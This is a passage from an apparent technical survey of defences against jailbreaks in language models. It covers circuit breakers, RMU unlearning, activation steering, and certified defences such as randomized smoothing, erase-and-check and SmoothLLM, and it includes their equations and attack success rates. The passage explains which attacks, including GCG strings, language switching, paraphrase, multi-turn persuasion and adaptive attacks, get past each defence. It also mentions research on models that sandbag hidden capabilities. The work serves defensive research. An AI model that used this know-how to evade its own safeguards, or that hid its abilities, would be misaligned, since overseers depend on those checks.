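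Some GCG strings still worked against ReFAT by getting the model to switch to Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suspect that it doesn't capture how the model represents harm in other kinds of language. They recommend computing it from a more varied set of instructions.

### Circuit breakers

ReFAT strengthens refusal but doesn't remove the internal representations that produce harmful answers. Zou and colleagues think this is the basic weakness of refusal training, because an attacker who gets past the refusal can still draw on those representations. Their method, circuit breaking, changes the representations so that a model that starts a harmful answer can't continue it coherently.

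Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has small trainable additions to its weights. Both read the same text, and two losses compare their representations at chosen layers, which for Llama-3 were layers 10 and 20. The first is the rerouting loss:

L_reroute = ReLU( cos( rep_orig(x_s), rep_cb(x_s) ) )

Here x_s is a harmful text, rep_orig and rep_cb are its representations in the frozen and trained copies, and cos is their cosine similarity. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the frozen copy's representation is (5, 5). The loss is 1 if the trained copy's representation is also (5, 5), 0.71 if it is (0, 5), and zero if it is (5, −5), which is at right angles to the original. Turning the representation past a right angle makes the cosine negative, which ReLU replaces with zero, so the loss for (−5, −5) is also zero.

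The second is the retention loss, which penalises any change to representations that should stay the same:

L_retain = ‖ rep_orig(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r) ‖₂

The text x_r comes from a set of ordinary material, and the double bars mean the length of the vector inside them. Training minimises the sum

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. All the weight is on rerouting at the start, and the two losses have equal weight by the end.

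The choice of training text matters as much as the formulas. The retained set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of correct refusals. When trained on the harmful set, a model that refuses well may never enter the internal states that training is supposed to change. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many harmful examples and kept the answers, so the model processes harmful text without a request to refuse.

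The original results covered nine attacks and a test with no attack. The table gives attack success rates for some of these, and its last row gives scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of ten. The adversarially trained Mistral model is R2D2.

| Test | Mistral | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3 | Llama-3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
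| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The proponents' best evidence is the comparison with R2D2. R2D2 does better than rerouting against GCG, the attack it was trained on, but PAIR still succeeds against it 60% of the time. Rerouting wasn't trained on any attack, yet it lowered the success rate of every attack tested. However, Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using fixed attack prompts from the same benchmark, so the attacks weren't entirely new to them.

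Rerouting also cut compliance with harmful requests by 84% in a model that accepts images, when the model was under an image attack. In an agent that can call outside tools, it cut harmful actions by 83%, even when the attacker forced the agent to begin its reply with a tool call.

Capability scores hardly changed, but they don't measure how often a model wrongly refuses requests. On a sample of real user conversations, that rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. An increase like Llama-3's, which almost tripled the rate, would matter to a company with millions of users.

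Another experiment qualifies the claim that the method works regardless of the attack. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model was well protected against harms in its own category, but its protection against other harms depended on how similar they were to the training examples. Training on broad categories generalized better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Developers who use rerouting may not need to anticipate attacks, but they still need to anticipate which kinds of harm to train against, which is probably easier but not trivial.

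Later attackers did much better against circuit breakers, and in the study by Nasr and colleagues they succeeded every time. Researchers still use the method as a standard point of comparison, as in *JPU* (2026), and some newer evidence favours it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the user gives a password. A fixed edit to the representations recovered 99% of the hidden performance from an ordinary locked model and none from a rerouted one. The rerouted model still performed almost as well as before when given the password, so rerouting had made the ability harder to reach without erasing it.

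### RMU and hazardous knowledge

Circuit breaking grew out of an earlier method with a more ambitious goal. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that someone who jailbroke it would find nothing useful. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover material close to what a weapon-maker would need, because publishing the most sensitive facts would be dangerous. They then developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to lower a model's score on the biology and computer security questions.

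RMU also combines two losses. The forget loss pushes every representation of hazardous text toward a single distant point:

L_forget = E over x_f of [ (1/N_f) Σ_t ‖ M_updated(t) − c·u ‖² ]

Here x_f is a hazardous text with N_f tokens, and the sum runs over each token t. M_updated(t) is the representation of that token at one chosen layer of the model in training. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training, and the constant c sets how far away the target is. The retain loss keeps other text where it was:

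L_retain = E over x_r of [ (1/N_r) Σ_t ‖ M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t) ‖² ]

M_frozen(t) is the representation of token t in an untouched copy of the model, and x_r is an ordinary text with N_r tokens. The total loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the weight of L_retain relative to L_forget. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and makes the method practical for large models.

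Li and colleagues found that later layers cannot process representations that have been made very large in an early layer, which would explain why a random target works. Dang and colleagues tried different targets, and their results support this explanation. When the target was the original representations plus a scaled random vector, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing gives. With a vector associated with truthfulness instead, the score fell to 28.2%, and the model also did better on a test of truthful answers. Removing a random direction by projection only lowered the score to 50.2%. So adding a large vector in almost any direction disrupts the knowledge, but projection works only if it removes the right direction.

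The original results were impressive for how little they cost in general ability.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Of three rival methods, the one that lowered Zephyr's biology score the most reduced it only to 43.8% and lost seven points on MMLU. To check whether the model still contained the knowledge but didn't output it, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the right answers from its representations at every layer. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. In a test of an early version of the method on just two questions, each from a different subject, GCG got an answer out of the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the treated model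 produced gibberish after 2,500.

RMU was less precise than the averages suggest. It also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. This happened partly because Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text for the retain loss. Text closer to the hazardous subjects might have protected more harmless knowledge, but they found that it also retaught the model the hazardous material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise praises the efficiency of such methods but criticises RMU for disturbing representations indiscriminately.

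RMU has been less effective on newer models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, gave four open models a single score combining forgetting and retained ability. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B, but by at most 0.01 for Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo-3. It also did little to reduce toxic language, perhaps because toxicity is represented across many layers, in directions that vary with depth. Even where RMU scores well, it may not remove the knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports recovering much of it by projecting out one direction.

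### Steering only when an input looks risky

Retraining isn't always an option, and steering can add protection while a model runs. Plain steering toward refusal is too blunt, however, because it makes the model refuse everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch:

h′ = h + f(s) · α · v

The refusal vector is v, and α is its strength. The number s measures how closely the representation h lines up with a second vector, which the developer computes from examples of requests the model should refuse. The switch f is 1 if s passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Developers can combine several such conditions so that the model refuses, for example, hate speech and adult content but answers everything else.

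*SafeSteer* replaces the switch with a dial. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, designed it for models that accept images as well as text. It works in four steps:

1. The model processes the input twice, once as it is and once with a short safety instruction added. The difference between the two representations is a rough vector pointing toward safer behaviour.
2. The defence strengthens the part of this vector that lies along a few directions found in advance from many harmful and harmless inputs, and weakens the rest as probable noise. Five directions worked best.
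3. A small classifier reads the model's last few layers and estimates the probability p that the input is malicious.
4. The defence adds the cleaned vector to the model's representation at a middle layer while the model writes the start of its answer.

The last step uses the formula

h′ = h + α₀(2p − 1) · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the cleaned vector and α₀ is the greatest strength allowed. Multiplying by ‖h‖ scales the change to the size of the representation. At p = 0.9 the model receives 80% of the full push toward safety, and at p = 0.5 it receives none. At p = 0.1, it receives the same 80% push in the opposite direction, which is meant to make answers to harmless questions more informative.

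Zeng and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests in eight forms. In their original results, the average attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA-v1.5, and from 24.4% to 3.7% on the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Scores on a general test of image understanding hardly changed. Answering harmless questions took 2.05 seconds on average instead of 1.71. This delay of about 20% is small, but more than the "negligible" overhead they describe.

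They also added the parts of the defence one at a time on LLaVA. The safety instruction alone cut attack success from 62.8% to 21.2%, but it ruined the model's usefulness until the classifier restricted it to risky inputs. Adding steering then cut the rate to 5.9%. The safety instruction, a single sentence of text, therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement, and the change to the representations accounted for the rest.

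If an attacker makes a harmful request look harmless to the classifier, the defence drops the safety instruction and steers the model away from safety. The classifier separated harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly in tests, but those tests used known attacks and an ordinary set of harmless questions. *NeuroArmor* (2026), which steers the model when a prompt's representations depart from those of safer versions of the same prompt, reports that borderline harmless requests remain hard to handle and that claims of robustness need broader testing.

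Other designers have tried to make the intervention more selective. *GAPS* (2026) selects which numbers in the representation to change based on whether each one currently looks more typical of the unwanted concept. Such methods may do less damage to ordinary answers, but they still require choosing how strongly to steer, and Wolf and colleagues have analysed mathematically how stronger steering reduces helpfulness.

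### Cheap protection without a proof

Proponents claim that these methods require little computation, preserve most of a model's capabilities and give some protection against attacks not used in training. Their own experiments support all three claims for the models and attacks they tried. For instance, Sheshadri and colleagues ran nearly all their training on a single GPU, with no run lasting more than twelve hours.

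The rerouting loss reduces the similarity between the original and retrained representations of harmful texts in the training set, but training stops after a preset number of steps, however much similarity remains. No theorem limits how similar the representations might be on other texts, or what later layers could still recover from a representation at right angles to the original. Zou and colleagues also restrict their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. Rerouting doesn't help when the same output is right in one setting and wrong in another.

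Many proponents would answer that an incomplete fix can still be valuable as one layer among several. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe, a small classifier that monitors the model's representations as it writes and stops it when an answer looks harmful. In a test with five settings on Llama-3, the better of two probes alone cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, and rerouting alone cut it to 3.1%. When the attack altered input vectors, 12.2% of attacks got past the probe and 9.6% got past rerouting. If the two failed independently, about 1.2% of such attacks would get past both.

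It is generous to assume that the probe and the rerouted model fail independently, because both learned from the same examples of harm. An unusual request that gets past one may well get past the other. The attackers in this test also didn't know about the probe and didn't try to deceive it. A better combination would use defenses that depend on different things, such as removing knowledge from the model and checking its answers with separate software.

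Li and colleagues also propose safeguards outside the model. Firms that make synthetic DNA could screen every order, and a company could offer the public a version without hazardous knowledge while giving approved virologists and security professionals the full version. Tiered access would also reduce the harm RMU does to legitimate research, but it works only while the company keeps control of the full model.

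## The case for certificates, and what they cover for prompts

A developer who reroutes or steers a model's internal representations can only report which attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls the resulting cycle of defences and stronger attacks on image classifiers a "cat-and-mouse game".

Advocates of certificates argue that more testing can't end the cycle of attacks and defences, because an attacker can try something outside the tests. A certificate guarantees that no attack from the set it covers can succeed, even if the attacker has read the proof and knows every weight in the model. Certificates also don't require the defender to find people as good at attacking as Nicholas Carlini, whereas the tests that sceptics recommend do, and such people are hard to find.

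This argument is sound, but the benefit depends on which attacks the set includes, and for prompts it is hard to define a set that includes the attacks people actually use. The certificates below all concern an attacker who can change only the prompt. Researchers have also looked for guarantees about representations, as in work on linear guardedness and the steering method BarrierSteer, and about unlearning and further training.

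### Randomized smoothing

Suppose a classifier f labels images as either cats or dogs. Randomized smoothing uses it to build a second classifier, g, which works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image x and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on each copy.
3. Return the label that f gave most often.

If f gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, then no change to the image shorter than R can alter g's answer, where

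R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of the curve lies less than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift each of a thousand pixels by about 8 steps out of 255.

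The proof starts from the fact that an attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, and f treats any given copy the same way whichever cloud it came from. Cohen and colleagues then ask which classifier would lose the most votes from the move. It turns out to be one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winning label's share falls from p to

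Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ)

In the example, a change of length 1 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. A change of length 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, so the certificate covers only changes shorter than that. No classifier can lose more votes than this, so the proof holds for any f, whatever its size or training. By contrast, exact certification methods in 2019 could handle only moderate-sized networks.

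The certificate applies only to g, and f remains as easy to fool as before. The guarantee also holds only with a stated probability, because p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius grows only to about 3.8σ.

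More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and for 49% of all images the label provably stayed correct under any change shorter than 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of images had both a correct label and a certified radius of at least 3.

### From pixels to tokens

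No word is 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so a defender can't add a little noise to a token. A defender can add noise to the vectors that tokens become inside the model, but the radius would then be a distance between vectors, and replacing a single word might move them farther than that. The radius in a text certificate is therefore usually a number of edits, and many certificates use random deletion as the noise.

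Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. A safety filter reads 10 of them at random, gives a verdict, and repeats this many times before taking a majority vote. If an attacker replaces 5 of the tokens, the chance that a sample misses all five is

ρ = C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.58

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A sample that misses the altered tokens is identical to one from the original prompt, so the filter's verdict on it is the same. In the worst case, the attacker controls the verdict on the other 42% of samples. The original verdict is safe if its share of the vote, minus 42 percentage points, is still above 50%. A certificate against 5 altered tokens therefore needs a clean vote above about 92%.

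If the attacker replaces 20 tokens, the probability ρ that a sample misses all of them is only about 9.5%. Even a unanimous vote on the clean prompt can't be certified then, because the attacker may control the other 90.5% of samples. A majority certificate requires ρ to be above one half, which in this example means at most 6 altered tokens.

If the filter read only 3 tokens each time, it could in principle certify against 20 changes, but more than 99% of the clean votes would have to agree. Three random tokens from a prompt rarely reveal what the user wants, so few filters would reach that level of agreement.

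### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence that doesn't use voting. Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if a safety filter flags the whole prompt or any version with up to d tokens removed from the end.

If an attacker adds up to d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the harmful prompt itself. If the filter flags that original prompt, the defence must reject the longer one, whatever the attacker added and however they found it.

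Researchers can therefore work out the certified accuracy without running any attacks, by running the filter on ordinary harmful prompts. The share it catches is a lower bound on the share the defence will catch under attack. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, this share was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model. The theorem gives no guarantee for a harmful prompt that the filter misses even without an attack.

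The guarantee also doesn't cover harmless prompts, which the defence rejects if even one shortened version looks harmful. With d = 20, the Llama 2 filter still let 97% of safe prompts through.

Removing tokens only from the end takes 21 filter calls when d = 20. Allowing for added tokens elsewhere takes many more. For a 120-token prompt, covering a block of up to 20 tokens at any position takes about 2,200 calls, and covering just 3 tokens scattered anywhere takes nearly 290,000. In 2023, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reported no known attack that scattered its tokens, so defenders could perhaps leave that case uncovered for now.

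### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that changing a few characters in a string optimised by GCG usually stops it from working. Their defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage q of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which replies are jailbreaks. If most are, the defence returns one of those; otherwise, including when there is a tie, it returns one of the safe replies.

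If each altered copy has a probability α of defeating the attack, the probability that the whole defence succeeds is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 up to N

With ten copies and α = 0.9, the defence succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. But voting lowers the success rate when α is low. With α = 0.3, the defence succeeds only 15% of the time, half as often as it would with a single altered copy.

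To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. Then α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k of those characters, which can be calculated by counting.

This assumption makes the guarantee much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee covers any change within the radius, whereas the SmoothLLM theorem applies only if the attacker has chosen a fragile string. An attacker can look for a less fragile one, and the defender can't tell in advance which kind the attacker will use.

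In its original tests, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an older open chat model, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. Because the defence's random character changes leave GCG without a usable gradient, they optimised strings against a smoother stand-in and then tested them on the real defence. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. Given the experience with hidden gradients in image classifiers, this is only weak evidence of robustness, because the stand-in may have been a poor guide to the real defence.

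### Measuring how attacks decay

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption behind SmoothLLM and found that it rarely holds. They changed more and more characters in attack strings for Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate didn't drop to zero at some number k, but declined along a curve and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with single characters changed at random, the curve was roughly

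success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

They therefore make the looser assumption that an attack with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. In their worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed 95% of the time and chooses ε = 0.05, for which the curve gives k = 6. If the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attacker's string, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy, each copy has at least a 93% chance of defeating the attack. Ten copies are more than enough to reach the 95% target.

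The new assumption is more realistic, but the curve comes from known attacks on particular models, so the guarantee holds only for attacks that decay in the same way. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that users must fit a new curve for each pair of model and attack, and they assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. Because the guarantee depends on measurements of old attacks, it has much the same weakness as a fixed test, even if the calculation is correct.

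### Certifying changed words

*CluCERT* and Certified Semantic Smoothing return to the token-deletion argument. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a model's answer will stay the same after a certain number of word substitutions. It uses a language model to cut the text down to its most important words, makes 1,000 versions with some words replaced by synonyms, discards versions whose meaning has changed too much, and takes a vote.

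The certificate requires the winning answer to lead by more than 2γ(1 − ρ), where ρ is again the chance of missing every altered word and γ is the greatest chance that a sample containing altered words gets a different answer. Setting γ = 1 would be cautious, but Wang and colleagues set it to roughly the winning answer's share of the vote, assuming that the model's prediction is nearly independent of whether altered words are present. An attacker would choose words to make that assumption false, so the reported radii are estimates, not strict guarantees.

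Even so, the radii are small. With ChatGPT-3.5, the average radius was 1.16 words for arithmetic problems, 1.58 for judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and 3.51 for sorting news articles by topic. These radii count changes to the shortened text, so they don't cover changes to the original that affect which words the language model keeps. The experiments concern classification and arithmetic, and it is unclear how well the method would work against jailbreaks.

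Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) present Certified Semantic Smoothing, a defence aimed directly at jailbreaks, in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They leave the system's instructions intact and hide a random selection of the user's tokens from the model. They also fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from fragments, because an unreliable vote would give a radius of zero. The certificate covers a limited number of replaced tokens, however the attacker chooses them.

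With 70% of tokens kept, GCG's reported success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the reported average certified radius was 14.6 tokens. That radius can't be correct, because a sample that keeps 70% of the tokens has only a 30% chance of leaving out even one altered token, and a majority certificate requires the chance of leaving out all altered tokens to be above 50%.

The theorem mistakenly requires the winning verdict to lead by only 1 − 2ρ, whereas the proof correctly shows that the lead must exceed 2 − 2ρ. In the 100-token example with 5 altered tokens, the theorem would certify a 60% vote, although the attacker could reduce it to 18%. The next table compares the paper's median radii with the largest radii that the proof allows.

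| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The measured drop in attack success may well be real, since it doesn't depend on the theorem. But the claim of a large certified radius with almost no loss of ability no longer holds. If the model keeps enough tokens to be useful, the certificate covers at most one altered token.

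### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. The defence randomly damages each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy as normal text, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating it. The model answers the rewritten copies, and if the majority vote is to accept, it answers the original prompt.

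Their theorem has no edit radius. It states that the defence will refuse with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ ½ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, the formula requires the probability α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.70. They also recommend using two copies to save compute, but the formula would then require α to be above 1, which is impossible, so it can't provide a 95% guarantee.

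A larger problem is that α depends on the prompt. Under the theorem, voting improves a refusal rate that is already good, but the refusal rate on a new attack may be low. A defender therefore can't use the guarantee to predict which attacks will fail.

The experiments are more useful. Lin and colleagues let PAIR attack several defences directly and revise its prompts in response. PAIR succeeded against SmoothLLM 60% of the time on Vicuna and 40% on GPT-3.5, compared with 22% and 16% against disrupt-and-rectify smoothing. This is a clear improvement, but most people would expect a "guaranteed" defence to fail less often.

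### What the guarantees cost

These defences vary enormously in the amount of computation they need. The next table gives typical figures from the original papers.

| Defence | Model calls per prompt | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | 21 filter calls, for up to 20 added tokens | 97% of safe prompts accepted |
| SmoothLLM | Usually at most 20 | Llama 2's score on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3% |
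| SmoothLLM with a probabilistic certificate | 10 in the worked example | Same defence, so similar losses at the same settings |
| CluCERT | 1,000 | 84.3% accuracy on news topics and 91.0% on sentiment |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | 100,000 to certify | Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | 10, plus any for rewriting | GPT-3.5's score for following instructions fell from 63.2% to 61.2% |

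The papers used different tasks, so the last column doesn't rank the defenses. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the instruction-following score fell from 63.2% to 47.2% with erase-and-check and to 44.0% with SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by answering the original prompt whenever the vote classified it as safe. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing also answers the original prompt in that case. But if the vote is wrong, the attacker gets an answer to the intact prompt.

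Ten calls per prompt might be acceptable for a few high-risk uses, but would be a large expense for a company with a billion users. Robey and colleagues answer that attackers need more queries, since GCG makes about 256,000 to produce one string. This comparison slightly understates the defender's burden, because the defender has to make the extra calls for every prompt, including harmless ones, while an attacker can reuse a successful string.

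### Paraphrase, persuasion and wrong verdicts

The main objection to all the certificates above is that an attacker can reword a request instead of making a small edit. Rewording a 100-token request might change 80 tokens, but these certificates cover perhaps 5 replacements or 20 additions.

Persuasion over several turns causes a similar problem. Even if a defender treated the conversation as one long prompt, every turn would add more text than the certificate allows. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite research in which manipulation across turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points.

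Tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that this gap matters in practice. On Vicuna, erase-and-check stopped every attack from GCG, which works by adding a string. But AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines different jailbreak strategies, succeeded 37% of the time.

A small edit can also change what a prompt means. "How do I poison a rat?" and "How do I poison a neighbour?" differ by one word. A filter with a certified radius of one word on the first question must give the same verdict on the second, so if only the second deserves a refusal, the filter must be wrong about one of them. A larger radius is therefore not always better for text. This is less of a problem for photographs, because a tiny change to the pixels almost never turns a cat into a dog. Erase-and-check partly avoids the problem because it certifies only refusals, but it can still wrongly refuse a request that added words have made innocent.

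One reply from advocates is to report certified accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues did, which counts a stable verdict only if it is also correct. This rules out a useless classifier that returns the same answer to everything. However, it establishes correctness only for prompts that somebody has already labelled, so a new prompt may still get a stable but wrong verdict.

Supporters of certificates can also argue that partial coverage is useful. If a proof rules out every added string of up to 20 tokens, testers can stop searching for such strings and work on paraphrases instead. I think this is the best argument for erase-and-check, whose premise is easy to verify. It is less convincing for SmoothLLM, because testers would first have to find out whether attackers can make strings that survive more character changes.

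A more ambitious response is to certify paraphrases as well. Robey and colleagues suggest replacing random character changes with changes that preserve meaning, and the rewriting step in disrupt-and-rectify smoothing moves in this direction. But a proof would need a precise definition of which prompts count as paraphrases of each other and a way to bound how much the model's behavior can differ between them, which none of these papers provides.

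### The Defense Trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that one kind of complete protection is impossible. The proof concerns a defence D that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model. A score f(x) measures how harmful the model's response to prompt x is, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ.

A developer might want the defence to have three properties:

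- Continuity: similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged, so D(x) = x.
- Completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

The theorem is that no defence can have all three if some prompts are safe, some are unsafe, the score is continuous, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning roughly that it has no gaps.

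A simple case shows the main idea of the proof. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with score f(x) = x and threshold τ = 0.5. The defence D must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged because those prompts are safe. Since D is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and the score there is 0.5, which isn't below the threshold. In a general connected space, the safe prompts also have a boundary of this kind, and a continuous defence that leaves them unchanged must leave some boundary point unchanged too.

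The proof is correct, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. But a prompt at the boundary isn't necessarily dangerous. If the developer sets the threshold τ low enough that responses at τ are still harmless, the failure makes no practical difference.

Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where harm rises steeply near the boundary. Suppose D can stretch distances by at most a factor K, and the score changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance along the path from a prompt to its rewrite. If harm rises faster than ℓ(K + 1) in some direction from the boundary point, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. This failure is more serious, but it requires the defence to move prompts in a direction where harm changes slowly.

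Their own experiment is an example. They mapped responses from GPT-3.5-turbo on a grid with 82 filled cells and built a smooth defence that moves prompts almost at right angles (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which harm falls fastest. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe. Those 3 did, and so did 65 others. When they instead used a defence that could move prompts up to 8 grid steps toward safety in one jump, no unsafe cells remained. A developer would prefer this second defence, which doesn't contradict the theorem because it isn't continuous.

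Real prompts are also strings of separate tokens, so they do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through the observed scores. That is true, but the boundary point on this surface may lie between real prompts, where no user can type it. They also prove a version for finite sets, which avoids the problem and shows that a complete defence that preserves safe prompts must send at least two different prompts to the same rewrite. This is hardly a drawback, because a defence that replaces a dangerous request with a harmless one is supposed to discard the dangerous part.

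The theorem doesn't cover many real defences, as Bhatt and colleagues make clear. A filter that blocks prompts outright, such as erase-and-check, falls outside it because the sudden jump between accepting and rejecting means the filter isn't continuous. SmoothLLM isn't covered either, because it alters safe prompts as well as harmful ones and judges the model's replies. The theorem also excludes human review, output filters, and training that changes how the model responds.

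The same mathematics can apply inside a model, however, because representations do form a connected space. Activation capping is continuous and leaves representations within the normal range unchanged. In the earlier toy example with a floor of 4, it moved (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6), whose component along the chosen direction is exactly 4. If "safe" means strictly above 4, capping cannot be complete, because it moves every low representation to the boundary. The developer can avoid this by choosing a floor where the model's behaviour is already acceptable, but finding that floor requires experiments.

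## What has been proved about projection and steering

Certificates for prompts mostly treat the model as a black box. Other theorems describe edits to its representations, such as what a projection removes or how far a steering vector can shift the model's answers. Several of these theorems are exact and easy to apply, but most concern average behaviour on a fixed collection of text, while an attacker looks for text outside that collection.

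### Linear guardedness means equal averages

A linear predictor bases its guess on a weighted sum of the entries of a representation h, plus a constant. The representation h linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor of that concept beats a constant guess under any convex loss. Convex losses include squared error and most other common ways of scoring a predictor.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a representation linearly guards a concept, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept beats the best constant guess, exactly when every class has the same average representation. One half of the proof takes any linear predictor and replaces each representation with the average of its class. Because the predictor is linear, its output for the class average equals the average of its outputs for the class, and because the loss is convex, the replacement can't increase the loss. If the class averages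 are equal, the predictor now gives the same output for every input, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor did on the real data.

For the other half, suppose the averages differ. Adding a very small weight along their difference to the best constant guess raises the output slightly for one class and lowers it slightly for the other. This reduces the loss that most classifiers use, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

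There is also an equivalent condition that is easy to check. Let c be 1 for texts in a class and 0 for all others. Then for each entry hᵢ of the representation,

Cov(hᵢ, c) = P(c = 1) · ( E[hᵢ | c = 1] − E[hᵢ] )

A developer can confirm linear guardedness by checking that every covariance between the representation and the concept is zero, because this is true exactly when each class's average representation equals the overall average.

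Projection achieved linear guardedness in the earlier toy example because it made the two averages equal. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction at one layer and position, and projecting it out only there would do the same for the harmful and harmless prompts in their sample. They projected it out at every layer, which has no such guarantee, because each layer has its own averages and edits to early layers change the averages in later ones.

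### The smallest edit that works

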